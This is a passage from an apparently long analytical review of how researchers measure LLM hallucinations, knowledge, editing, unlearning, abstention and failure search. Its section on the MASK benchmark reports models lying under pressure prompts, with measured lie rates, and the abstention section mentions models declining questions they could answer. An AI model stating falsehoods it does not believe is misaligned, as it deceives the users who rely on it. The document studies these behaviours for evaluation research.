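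There is some risk of circularity, because the labels depend on whether changing the prompt helps. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods under test receive only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that use no paraphrases. That is fair, but some gap was to be expected, because a right answer that never appears across many versions of a question likely has a low probability under most conditions.

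Another remedy for ignorance is to let the model decline to answer. Kim and colleagues added a version of the prompt that invited the model to say it didn't know. Confabulations fell from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, while expressions of doubt rose from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions stayed at 62–64%, partly because the labelling rule counts an error as a semantic illusion if the model gives even one right answer, regardless of whether it expresses doubt elsewhere.

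Semantic illusions are also a much looser category than errors despite knowledge, which helps explain why they make up over 60% of wrong answers, compared with 5–10% for errors despite knowledge. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama answered 13%. Few such questions would pass a six-out-of-six test. More questions also qualify as the number of attempts grows. A question with a 5% chance of a right answer each time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a 79% chance in thirty.

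There is good evidence, at least for small models, that the two kinds of error respond differently, but weaker evidence that each needs its own remedy.

### What a fixed set can record

An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers to questions the model can answer from those to questions it can't, and researchers often don't either. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. About 14 concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and about ten of those had never checked whether a different wording, instruction or decoding setting would remove the error.

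But this limitation comes from asking each question only once. Kim and colleagues could sort each model's errors because they asked the same questions in several ways. Calderon and colleagues also separated missing facts from failures of recall, using the same facts for all 13 models. Different models can therefore share the same questions, as long as the labels are specific to each model.

Simhi and colleagues' datasets fit this description, since the researchers labelled one shared pool separately for each model. A tester who keeps the full pool and all the labels can produce both an ordinary accuracy score and a tailored set.

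### How far models' errors overlap

If all models knew the same things and made the same mistakes, one set of labels would do for all of them. Simhi and colleagues tested whether they do, using Jaccard similarity, but *HACK*'s description of the calculation is confusing. For errors despite knowledge, it defines the union as all the questions that are not errors from ignorance for the two models, which, taken literally, would include thousands of questions both models answered correctly.

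They can't have calculated that. On TriviaQA, each model got at most 6.4% of its known questions wrong under these prompts, so the literal formula could hardly give a value above 0.064, but the reported values start at 0.09. In a footnote, they also describe the unions as containing at least a few hundred examples, an odd description if there were many thousands. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues describe the comparison more clearly, as the similarity between two models' errors among questions both models know. The union is then the set of those questions that at least one model got wrong.

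The result should be compared with chance. If two models each get a share *p* of the questions wrong, independently of each other, they share *p*² of the questions as errors, and at least one fails on 2*p* − *p*². The expected similarity is

*J* = *p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*).

At an error rate of 5%, this is 0.026. Jaccard values are hard to interpret directly, so the table also gives the share of one set that appears in the other. For two sets of equal size, that share is 2*J* / (1 + *J*).

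| Sets compared | Jaccard similarity | Share of one set found in the other | Jaccard similarity by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions of two models, TriviaQA | about 0.82 | 90% | 0.49 |
| Known questions of two models, Natural Questions | about 0.64 | 78% | 0.19 |
| Errors despite knowledge of two models | 0.09–0.16 | 17–28% | 0.026 at a 5% error rate, 0.053 at 10% |
| Errors despite knowledge of one model under two kinds of prompt | 0.29–0.47 | 45–64% | 0.026 at a 5% error rate, 0.053 at 10% |

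The models' errors overlap several times more than they would by chance. Some questions are probably harder for all three models, and some may have poor reference answers that all three fail to match. Even so, any two of the models share only a minority of their errors.

Part of this difference comes from instability. When the same model gets a different kind of mild prompt, 36–55% of its errors disappear and others take their place. Which questions a model gets wrong despite knowing the answer therefore depends partly on the prompt. But one model's errors under two kinds of mild prompt overlap much more than two models' errors under the same kind, so instability doesn't explain all of the difference.

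The difference in known questions has a large effect on this kind of test, even on TriviaQA, where it may look small by comparison. Suppose a tester takes 100 TriviaQA questions that Llama knows and gives them to Mistral under a new prompt. Mistral knows about 90 of them and gets perhaps 5% of those wrong, which makes four or five errors despite knowledge. It will probably also fail most of the ten questions it doesn't know. Roughly two-thirds of the apparent errors despite knowledge would then be due to lack of knowledge. On Natural Questions, where Mistral would know only about 78 of the 100, the share would probably be higher.

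A model so rarely gives wrong answers to questions it can answer that a few questions it can't answer, if included in the known set, can outnumber those errors. This seems to be the best argument for sorting questions separately for each model.

### Training detectors on a model's own errors

Simhi and colleagues also argue for separate sets on the grounds that they produce better error detectors. Their detectors are probes that predict whether a model's answer is right. They trained probes on two types of data:

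- The model-specific data consisted of the model's own answers to questions it knew. The snowballing prompt had made some of these answers wrong.
- The generic data paired each question with the reference answer and with a wrong answer written by Mistral, which had seen the correct answer and been told to produce an incorrect one.

They then tested both types of probe on each model's own right answers and the errors it made despite knowing the answer. The model-specific probes were more accurate for all three models on both datasets.

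The generic set was not a very fair comparison because it differed from the test data in who wrote the answers, whether the answers were sincere attempts, and whether the model knew the questions. The experiment therefore can't show which of these differences mattered. A probe trained on the generic set might learn to recognize text that someone has inserted after a question, which wouldn't help when the model writes every answer itself.

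Simhi and colleagues point out that the generic set should have favored Mistral, since Mistral wrote its wrong answers, yet the generic probes did worse for Mistral too. But a model inventing a falsehood on request may be in a very different internal state from one making a mistake. A better comparison set would contain the same model's natural errors, not sorted by whether the model knew the answer, or natural errors from a different model.

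In the second experiment, Simhi and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict an error before the model wrote its answer. They trained model-specific probes on activations at the end of the question, and these often predicted errors. The generic probes did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. But the researchers had trained the generic probes at the end of an answer, which put them at a disadvantage at the end of the question. Model-specific probes trained at the end of an answer were also weak there, reaching 60–70% accuracy in some layers on TriviaQA and doing poorly on Natural Questions.

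The case for model-specific labels is stronger for early prediction. The generic set pairs every question with both a right and a wrong answer, so the two cases are identical until the answer begins. Another model's labels would differ between questions, but with an overlap of 17–28%, most of the questions labeled as errors would not be errors for the target model.

Other studies have mixed results, partly because they test different kinds of transfer. In a small pilot, *CHORD* (2026) trained three types of detector on one 8-billion-parameter model and applied them directly to two others, where they performed close to chance. This shows that a probe has to be fitted to the model whose activations it reads, since two models may represent the same information differently. Whether the model also needs its own questions is a separate issue that the pilot doesn't settle.

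A probe can also be attached to one model while it reads another model's answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on each of five models' own text also detected false content in the other models' text, and that larger models made better detectors. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a similar result on TriviaQA. Matching the detector to the model that wrote the answer helped somewhat, but the detector's size seemed to matter more.

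Neither study separates the errors a model makes despite knowing the answer from those it makes out of ignorance, so a detector could have done well mainly by catching errors from ignorance. The studies do make it doubtful that error detection in general requires a separate dataset for each model. Whether detecting errors made despite knowledge requires one seems to be an open question.

*HACK* suggests that a tester who builds a separate set may not need one for every prompt. Its probes lost less than five percentage points when trained on errors from one kind of prompt and tested on another. The questions a model gets wrong change with the prompt, but its activations during those errors seem to have something in common.

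### Confident errors

A model can be confident when it makes an error despite knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, reported this first, and the later paper extends it to more prompts. They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens
- semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and is low when they nearly all mean the same thing

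For each measure, *HACK* looked for the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones among known questions, and counted wrong answers above it as confident errors. These made up 9–43% of wrong answers to known questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. By the first measure, 18% of Mistral's wrong answers to known questions were confident errors on TriviaQA, and 40% on Natural Questions. At its error rates under the realistic prompts, that would be roughly 1 and 4 confident errors per 100 known questions, respectively.

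These errors are more stable across prompts than most. Under two different prompts, Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA had a Jaccard similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.04 for random subsets of its errors of the same size. The comparison with random subsets exaggerates how much confidence matters, because Llama's least confident errors had a similarity of 0.18. Confident errors were still more stable than the least confident ones in every model tested, and the difference was larger for models trained to follow instructions.

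Instruction training also seems to make a model's certainty a worse guide to whether its answer is correct. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

A remedy can catch most of a model's errors and still miss most of the confident ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them confident, and a method catches 75 of the other 80 but only 5 of the confident ones. Its overall success rate is 80%, but its rate on confident errors is 25%. Simhi and colleagues report the rate on confident errors separately, as the CM-Score (short for certainty misalignment).

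Methods that decline to answer when the model seems uncertain did well on errors overall but much worse on confident ones. This is almost inevitable, since the test selects errors on which the model seems certain. Prompts intended to make the model more careful also did much worse on confident errors, which is more informative because the selection doesn't guarantee it. Probes did only slightly worse on them. Increasing the proportion of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% improved on existing methods by a further 1–5%.

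Confident errors are also hard to detect when the model doesn't know the answer. In Kim and colleagues' tests, uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained after the model was invited to admit ignorance. Sorting errors by confidence may be at least as useful for choosing an error detector as sorting them by whether the model knows the answer.

### Larger and newer models

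Simhi and colleagues measured their error rates and overlaps on three models with 7–9 billion parameters and, for confident errors, also on versions trained to follow instructions. They tested confident errors on Gemma-2-27B too, which gave its wrong answers with about as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, but even that model is small by current standards. The models answered trivia questions without reasoning first, in at most five tokens, or ten in the experiments on confident errors. The researchers note that they induced the errors, and that errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

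Calderon and colleagues ran the closest test on frontier models. Even with reasoning turned on, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the facts. They had encoded nearly all of the facts, so most of these failures involved facts they had encoded, the reverse of the pattern in the small models. Reasoning helped mainly with encoded facts, so the two kinds of failure seem to respond differently in stronger models too.

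The definitions differ, however. Calderon and colleagues test encoding with a passage, typically about 100 words long, that is a much stronger cue than three unrelated example questions. A fact can therefore count as encoded even if the model would fail the six-answer test on it.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models for a different kind of failure. They wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The model had to choose between the two names. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately to check whether the model knew them.

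Error rates on the 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many cases, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it had answered the separate questions correctly. All the models were tested on the same questions, so this is another fixed set that can distinguish errors due to ignorance from errors with other causes.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are common in training data. In their mathematical model, the odds of the tempting answer depend largely on how much more often its association appears than the correct one. But the derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two answers, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

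The second test needs almost no factual recall. One question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, and models may recommend walking, which would leave the car behind. On 500 everyday questions of this sort, the Gemini model got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

These results show that newer models can fail to use information they have. But choosing between two scientists requires a model to combine several facts and handle a negation, so it could fail even if it recalled every fact. The rates are not comparable with the 4–14% that Simhi and colleagues found when they changed only the text around a question. Repeating their experiment on a frontier model, with reasoning on and off and with the original prompt as a control, would show whether such changes still cause wrong answers.

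## Tests whose meaning depends on what the model knows

A tester can interpret an accuracy score without knowing what the model knows, but some other tests, such as those for lying or for deleted knowledge, require some record of it. A model can't lie about something it has no view on, and a developer can't delete a fact that the model never learned. In most of the cases below, testers still seem able to use the same questions for every model.

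### Lying

Ren and colleagues built each example in MASK around a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each one, people wrote a pressure prompt, which sets a realistic task (drafting a press statement, for instance) that gives the model a reason to claim something false. The test has three steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt. What it claims about the proposition is its statement, *S*.
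2. The model answers neutral questions about the proposition three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they give its belief, *B*. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, it has no belief.
3. A second language model converts each response into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values.

With *T* for the true answer, the two scores over all examples are

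honesty = 1 − *P*(*S* ≠ *B*)

accuracy = *P*(*B* = *T*).

Evasive replies and examples without a belief don't count as lies. If the test compared the model's statement *S* with the truth *T*, it would count a sincere mistake as a lie and miss the lie of a model that believed a falsehood but stated the truth. Ren and colleagues also avoided pressure prompts that cite new evidence, because the evidence might change what the model believes, and its neutral answers would then be the wrong standard.

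The table gives their results for five models from 2024 and early 2025. The last column is the "Honest" figure divided by the sum of the "Honest" and "Lied" figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Honesty score | Honest share of honest and lying replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 18% |
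| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 72.0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 51% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (correlation −0.60).

The honesty score still depends partly on how much a model knows. Llama 3.2 1B has the best score of any model in the paper, mainly because on 73% of the examples it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. On examples where the models were clearly honest or clearly lying, it was honest less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the examples on which each model had no belief, and the correlation between compute and honesty became weaker but stayed negative. When they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as dishonesty, excluding those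 examples made the correlation disappear. The evidence that larger models lie more is therefore weaker than the evidence that they aren't more honest.

The corrected analysis in effect uses a tailored set for each model. Ren and colleagues could make these sets afterwards because every model had answered the same questions and the labels recorded which questions each model had a belief about.

The comparison is also weak because a lie in MASK has nearly the same form as an error despite knowledge. In both cases, the model gives one answer under a neutral prompt and another under a different prompt, and the difference is whether it intends to deceive. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that gave the model an incentive to deceive, but didn't check each reply for intent. Mild prompt changes with no such incentive made small models miss 4–14% of the questions they knew, so some of the recorded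 lies may be ordinary mistakes. Testing each pressure prompt with the incentive removed would show how many.

There is some evidence that most of them aren't. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether its reply had been truthful, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. But about 67% of the clear cases were lies, so a model that always said it had lied would have matched that share of the labels.

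### Using search results

A test of search is misleading if the model could have answered without searching. One benchmark in *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* is the unfiltered set of all 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a collection of research tasks. Three models answered 19–23% of these questions correctly without search and 40–44% with a standard search method. If the models still correctly answered every question they had answered without search, about half of their correct answers with search didn't require it.

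The paper's main claim is that the more a model reasons before it searches, the worse it uses the search results. To test this, the researchers varied the length of the earlier reasoning and made sure the search results contained every document needed to answer the question. Performance fell as the reasoning grew longer. Questions the model could answer from memory would have hidden part of this effect, because the model would get them right whether or not it read the documents.

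The researchers therefore applied their eight-answer filter to the other four benchmarks. An answer counted as right if it shared enough words with the reference answer or, for the FRAMES benchmark, satisfied a language model acting as judge. The numbers that remained were:

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 400 | 400 | 450 | 400 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 400 | 400 | 450 | 370 |
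| QwQ-32B | 400 | 400 | 450 | 389 |

In the first three benchmarks, the researchers took the same number of questions of each type after filtering, and in FRAMES they took at most 400, so the equal numbers don't mean that the models failed equally often. Only the figures of 370 and 389 show how many questions the filter left.

As with the six-answer test, some questions the model occasionally gets right will still count as unknown. This has little effect on the paper's main comparisons, because they test different search methods with the same model and questions.

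A tester could get the same information without removing any questions by asking each one with and without search and recording both results. The model's score with search on the questions it failed without search would be the one the researchers wanted. The other questions, which the filter would remove, would show how often search results turn a right answer into a wrong one, which is also a failure to use search well. Filtering first reduces the number of search runs, which helps if they are expensive, but the measurement doesn't require it.

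### Editing a fact

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, use the example of making a model say that Apple developed the Chrome browser. A good edit changes the answer for every wording of the question and leaves other facts unchanged. Both requirements depend on what the model knew before the edit. If the model never knew who developed Chrome, the researcher has added a fact instead of changing one. If it already gave wrong answers about other browsers, there was no correct knowledge for the edit to damage.

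On CounterFact, a common editing benchmark, Park and colleagues therefore kept only the facts that the model stated correctly before the edit. After 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their method preserved 74% of the neighboring facts, compared with 31% for AlphaEdit, the strongest earlier method they tested.

The same filter failed on zsRE, another benchmark, where it left only 144 of 19,086 items (under 1%) for Llama 3. Park and colleagues attribute this mostly to the form of the answers. The reference answers in zsRE are short names, but the model tends to reply in sentences, and its first word was "the" on 4,902 items. In their own example, however, the model named a different Beijing airport from the one in the reference answer, which suggests that it also lacked some of the facts.

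They used the model's own reply to each neighboring question before the edit as the standard, instead of the 144 items, and checked whether its first few tokens stayed the same afterward. Their method kept the first four tokens of 40% of replies, compared with 18% for AlphaEdit. It also did better on the other two models they tested, as it had on CounterFact.

As in MASK, every model can be given the same questions, because each one is compared with itself. Keeping a wrong answer therefore counts as a success, which is reasonable for a test of side effects, where any unintended change is unwelcome. The comparison doesn't improve the test of the edits themselves, because their success rate on zsRE still mixes changed facts with added ones.

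It takes less work to guess what models know. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) prompted a language model to write side-effect questions about common knowledge that a model such as Llama 3.1 would probably get right. This gives one set of questions that can be used across models and includes few facts they don't know, but it can't detect damage to obscure knowledge, which may be easier to lose.

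### Removing a fact

Unlearning aims to remove information from a trained model, such as data a person has asked a company to delete. The developer starts with a forget set, which lists the facts to remove. The usual test measures how many of these facts the model can still state afterward, so it exaggerates success if the model never learned some of them. Suppose a forget set has 100 facts, of which the model knew 40, and after unlearning it can still state 10. Its score of 10% looks like 90% removal, but it has lost only 30 of the 40 facts it knew, or 75%.

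Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Confess What You Know* that a badly matched forget set also harms the model. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, because invented facts let researchers control what a model has learned. For each of 20 authors, they taught a model ten facts and withheld five others. They then tried to remove five of the learned facts, either alone or together with the five withheld ones. They used gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the listed answers less likely.

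| Average probability of the correct answer | Before | Learned facts only | Learned and never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned facts left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the never-learned facts to the request hardly improved removal but did much more damage to facts about other authors. The extra damage wasn't just a result of the procedure having gone further. Twelve steps earlier, the procedure had removed slightly less of the target with the larger request (0.350) than it eventually did with the smaller one, yet the probability for facts about other authors had already fallen to 0.435. When the request instead omitted some of an author's learned facts, those facts faded only about as much as facts about unrelated people, so private information would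 have stayed in the model.

Kim, Lee and colleagues propose building the forget set from what the model can recall. They prompt the model for facts about a person, ask follow-up questions, then ask each resulting question several times and discard what the model doesn't repeat consistently. On TOFU, 54% of the forget set still concerned facts the model had never learned, compared with 68% and 91% for two other ways of prompting the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that researchers need to check generated forget sets against each model.

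Unlearning is the clearest case for giving each model its own questions. In most tests, a badly chosen question only distorts the score, but in unlearning it also changes what the procedure does to the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching every model the same invented facts, as TOFU does. This works well for comparing removal methods, but a company can't use it to find out which facts about a real person its model has learned.

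### Declining to answer

A model that knows its limits should answer when it is likely to be right and otherwise say that it doesn't know. It might seem that testing this requires a list of what the model knows. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, do without one. They put the same 6,000 questions on 42 topics to every model, without search, and tell it that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the numbers of these replies are *c*, *p*, *i* and *a*, the main score is

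Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A right answer adds as much to the score as a wrong one subtracts. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it changes the expected score by *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.5. Under plain accuracy, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

Jackson and colleagues also report

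hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Its denominator is specific to each model, so this is a conditional score of the sort a tailored set would give, calculated from a fixed one.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, and the best index score, at 4.8. Only three of the 36 models had an index score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

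Scores are much higher now. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model at 57%. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026), a blog post from June, quotes hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for the open-weight GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5's accuracy and hallucination rate together imply that it answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly and had an index of about 20.

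In November, Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a revised version of the benchmark, the lowest among models with at least 45% accuracy. If the definition of the rate is unchanged, the model gave wrong answers to at most about 2% of the questions, and its index would be at least 42. Revisions to the questions could explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

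An index based on one answer per question doesn't show why wrong answers are wrong, since errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance carry the same penalty. It also doesn't show whether the model declined questions it could have answered. Suppose two models each give 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and decline 30 questions. Both have an index of 10 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If the first would have got 25 of its declined questions right, and the second none, then the first is far too cautious and the second was right to decline. Asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer would distinguish the two models, and this doesn't need a new question set either.

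The weight given to the hallucination rate also matters. According to Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, accuracy on this benchmark now makes up 10% of the company's general index of model ability, and the non-hallucination rate makes up 5%. If the non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that declined every question would earn 5 of those 15 points, more than the 4.5 earned by a model that never declined and got 45% right.

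### Applying knowledge

A tester can also make models' knowledge more equal by giving them all the facts they need. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, do this for Korean exam questions. They first had GPT-5.4 label 7,340 questions from existing benchmarks, and found that 61% needed only recall. Among the others, accuracy fell from 88.5% when the question stated how a rule fits the case to 60.0% when the model had to choose between competing rules. But the harder questions also needed more specialist knowledge, so the drop could have come from either that or the need to choose between rules.

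To separate the two, they wrote new questions, at three levels, that use the same facts as an old one but are harder to work out. In an A1 question, the text makes clear how the rule matches the case. In an A2 question, one rule applies, but the model must judge whether the case meets its conditions. In an A3 question, two or more rules compete, and the model must decide which one governs.

For each original question, GPT-5.5 listed the facts needed to solve it, how they relate to one another, and what knowledge was off limits. Kim, Kang and colleagues call this list the anchor bundle. GPT-5.5 then wrote harder multiple-choice questions within those limits. With the bundle, 1.9% of the new questions needed outside facts, compared with 20.4% when GPT-5.5 was simply told to use only the original question's knowledge.

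The model wrote 1,964 candidate questions. Of these, 623 passed an automated check of eleven criteria and were too hard for a weaker model, GPT-5-nano. Human annotators reviewed 301 of them and approved 252, and another 35 passed after revision, for a final set of 287.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify the errors three Korean models made on 30 sets of questions that cover all three levels. Failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3% of errors at A1, 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3. These shares could rise merely because other errors became rarer, but the percentages and question counts imply that application failures also rose as a share of all answers, from about 28% (25 of 90) at A1 to 54% (70 of 129) at A3. This increase is smaller than the increase in their share of errors.

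Knowledge failures fell over the same range, from about 31% of answers to 10%. That is odd if all three levels need the same facts, because a model that lacks a fact at A1 should still lack it at A3. The researchers started from questions that at least two of the three models had got wrong, which would inflate errors of every kind at A1 and may partly explain the drop. The longer cases may also help a model recall the relevant rule, or GPT-5.4 may have classified similar errors differently at different levels.

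Kim, Kang and colleagues also gave eight models three of the relevant facts with each question. Seven of them reached 83–100% at A2. At A3, accuracy across the eight was 63–94%, and a further explanation of how the rules relate added 3–15 points. With the facts supplied, the models made more errors at A3, the harder level, as one would expect if the remaining difficulty lies in applying the facts. Some of those errors could still come from a needed fact that wasn't among the three. Without any help, the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 93.3% on the matched questions at both levels.

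Unlike tailoring, this approach gives every model the same questions, doesn't require anyone to sort them by what each model knows, and keeps the comparison fair when a new model arrives. It looks like the better choice for testing reasoning from given rules.

Supplying the rule in the prompt doesn't test recall. A model solving a case unaided has to notice which rule is relevant and then retrieve it, and supplying the rule removes both steps. If the model fails unaided but succeeds with the rule, it may not have known the rule, or it may have known it but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues traced most of GPT-5.2's factual errors to failures of recall, so this ambiguity affects a large share of errors in strong models. A third condition, in which the tester asks for the rule by itself, would help distinguish the two explanations.

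| Fact asked by itself | Case without the fact | Case with the fact | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model knows the fact but doesn't use it in the case |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model lacks the fact or can't recall it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't apply the fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't apply the fact, and may also lack it |

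This test can also use a shared set of questions, but the tester has to ask for the rule in a separate conversation. Otherwise, the model's statement of the rule will be in its context when it answers the test question.

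## Choosing questions because a model gets them wrong

Supplying the facts suits a tester who wants to compare how well models reason. A developer who wants to repair one model needs to find its failures, which is slow with random questions. If the model is right 95% of the time, the developer has to ask about 20 questions for each failure. A search that uses the failures found so far to choose the next questions can find more failures with fewer questions.

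### Searching for failures

Song and colleagues call their search stochastic error ascent (SEA). It covers 28.8 million paragraphs from English Wikipedia and works as follows:

1. Draw 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about them, 25 per paragraph, including reworded versions.
2. Put the questions to the model. If it gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, that paragraph becomes a source error and leaves the pool.
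3. Find the articles whose summaries most resemble the source errors, then the most similar paragraphs within those articles. Pick 40 of these at random for the next round.
4. Link each source error to the later paragraphs it led to. If the model does well on those, stop searching near that source error.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Song and colleagues compared SEA with two earlier methods on eight models. SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents tasks without an outside source, and its cost per error was 599 times lower. These ratios are hard to interpret because the researchers counted failed tasks for one method and failed paragraphs for the other.

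The comparison with AutoBencher, which also draws on Wikipedia, is fairer because both methods used the same number of questions. On average, models got 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's. SEA therefore found 26.7% more errors, and each error cost a ninth as much to find. When the researchers replaced the search with randomly chosen paragraphs, the error rate barely rose from round to round, which suggests that most of SEA's gain comes from following earlier failures.

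SEA looks for failures on similar topics, but a model may make the same kind of mistake on very different topics. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, try to find such patterns. Their system, ProbeLLM, starts from existing benchmark questions and grows a tree in which each new question develops from an earlier one. It has a broad mode, which asks for a topic unlike those covered so far, and a narrow mode, which changes details such as a name in an earlier question. To decide which question *v* to develop next, it computes

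*E*(*v*) / *N*(*v*) + *β* √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)),

where *N*(*v*) is the number of questions already developed from *v*, *E*(*v*) is how many of those the model failed, and *u* is the question that *v* came from. The first term favors areas where the model often fails. The second favors areas with few questions so far, and *β* sets the balance between them.

GPT-5.2 writes the questions and can search the web or run code to establish the right answers. It then describes each of the model's errors, and a clustering program groups failures with similar questions and errors. Finally, GPT-5.2 describes each group from a few typical failures and some borderline ones, which are paired with similar questions the model got right to help show where the weakness stops.

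Across 12 models and five starting benchmarks, the models failed 31–90% of ProbeLLM's questions. Llama-3.1-8B failed 71–90% of them, compared with 38–67% of the questions from AutoDetect, an earlier method. Its failures on ProbeLLM's questions formed 19 groups, compared with four for its failures on the existing benchmarks. However, 37% of the failures ProbeLLM found for this model fitted no group, so many of them may be isolated mistakes. Further training on 150–200 failures found by ProbeLLM improved two models on error-prone questions without lowering their scores on ordinary benchmarks.

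A developer may already have many failures from ordinary benchmark runs but no explanation for them. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain them. For each wrong answer, the language model receives the question, the reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It lists the steps a correct answer needs, finds the first major error and gives it a short label. It then sorts the labels into categories and subcategories.

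The researchers applied this method, ErrorMap, to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and derived 17 main categories of error. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, about 44% of the errors had only a weak connection to reasoning. Many were mistakes in calculation or counting, or answers that left out a required element. Some people would count calculation mistakes as reasoning failures, which would lower the 44% figure.

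When ErrorMap sorted GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into categories, the proportions were similar to those from an earlier manual analysis. In another check, a second language model chose the assigned category over a random alternative in 92% of cases, but this is less convincing because a random alternative will often be obviously wrong.

### A list of failures is not a failure rate

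A search for questions that a model gets wrong finds the topic where failures are most frequent, which may not contain most of the failures. Suppose a pool has a million questions, and a model fails half of the 20,000 questions on one obscure topic and 5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 5.9%, but a search that settles on the obscure topic will produce a rate near 50%. Of the model's 59,000 failures, 49,000, or 83%, are on other topics.

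A random sample of 1,000 questions would estimate the overall rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. In principle, a tester could also estimate it from a targeted search by giving more weight to questions the search was unlikely to choose. To do this, the tester must know each question's chance of selection, and every question's chance must be above zero. After the first round, SEA gives most paragraphs no chance of selection, so no weighting of the later rounds can recover the rate. The first round is closer to a random sample, but it uses only 40 paragraphs, and a model tends to get questions about the same paragraph right or wrong together.

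The results of a search also depend on how long it runs. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, deeper searches produced higher error rates for the same models on four of the five benchmarks. In searches that started from MMLU questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 68% of the resulting questions wrong and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 36% wrong. Each model answered a different set of questions, so the gap reflects both differences between the models and differences in how well the searches went.

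Ashury-Tahan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by randomly sampling a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset. The share of sampled failures in each category can therefore describe the models' failures on those benchmarks. They chose random sampling partly because most of the more sophisticated methods introduce a bias.

### Failures due to chance

A model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and not on others, so selecting the questions it missed on one attempt selects partly for bad luck. In the following example, the model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 500.

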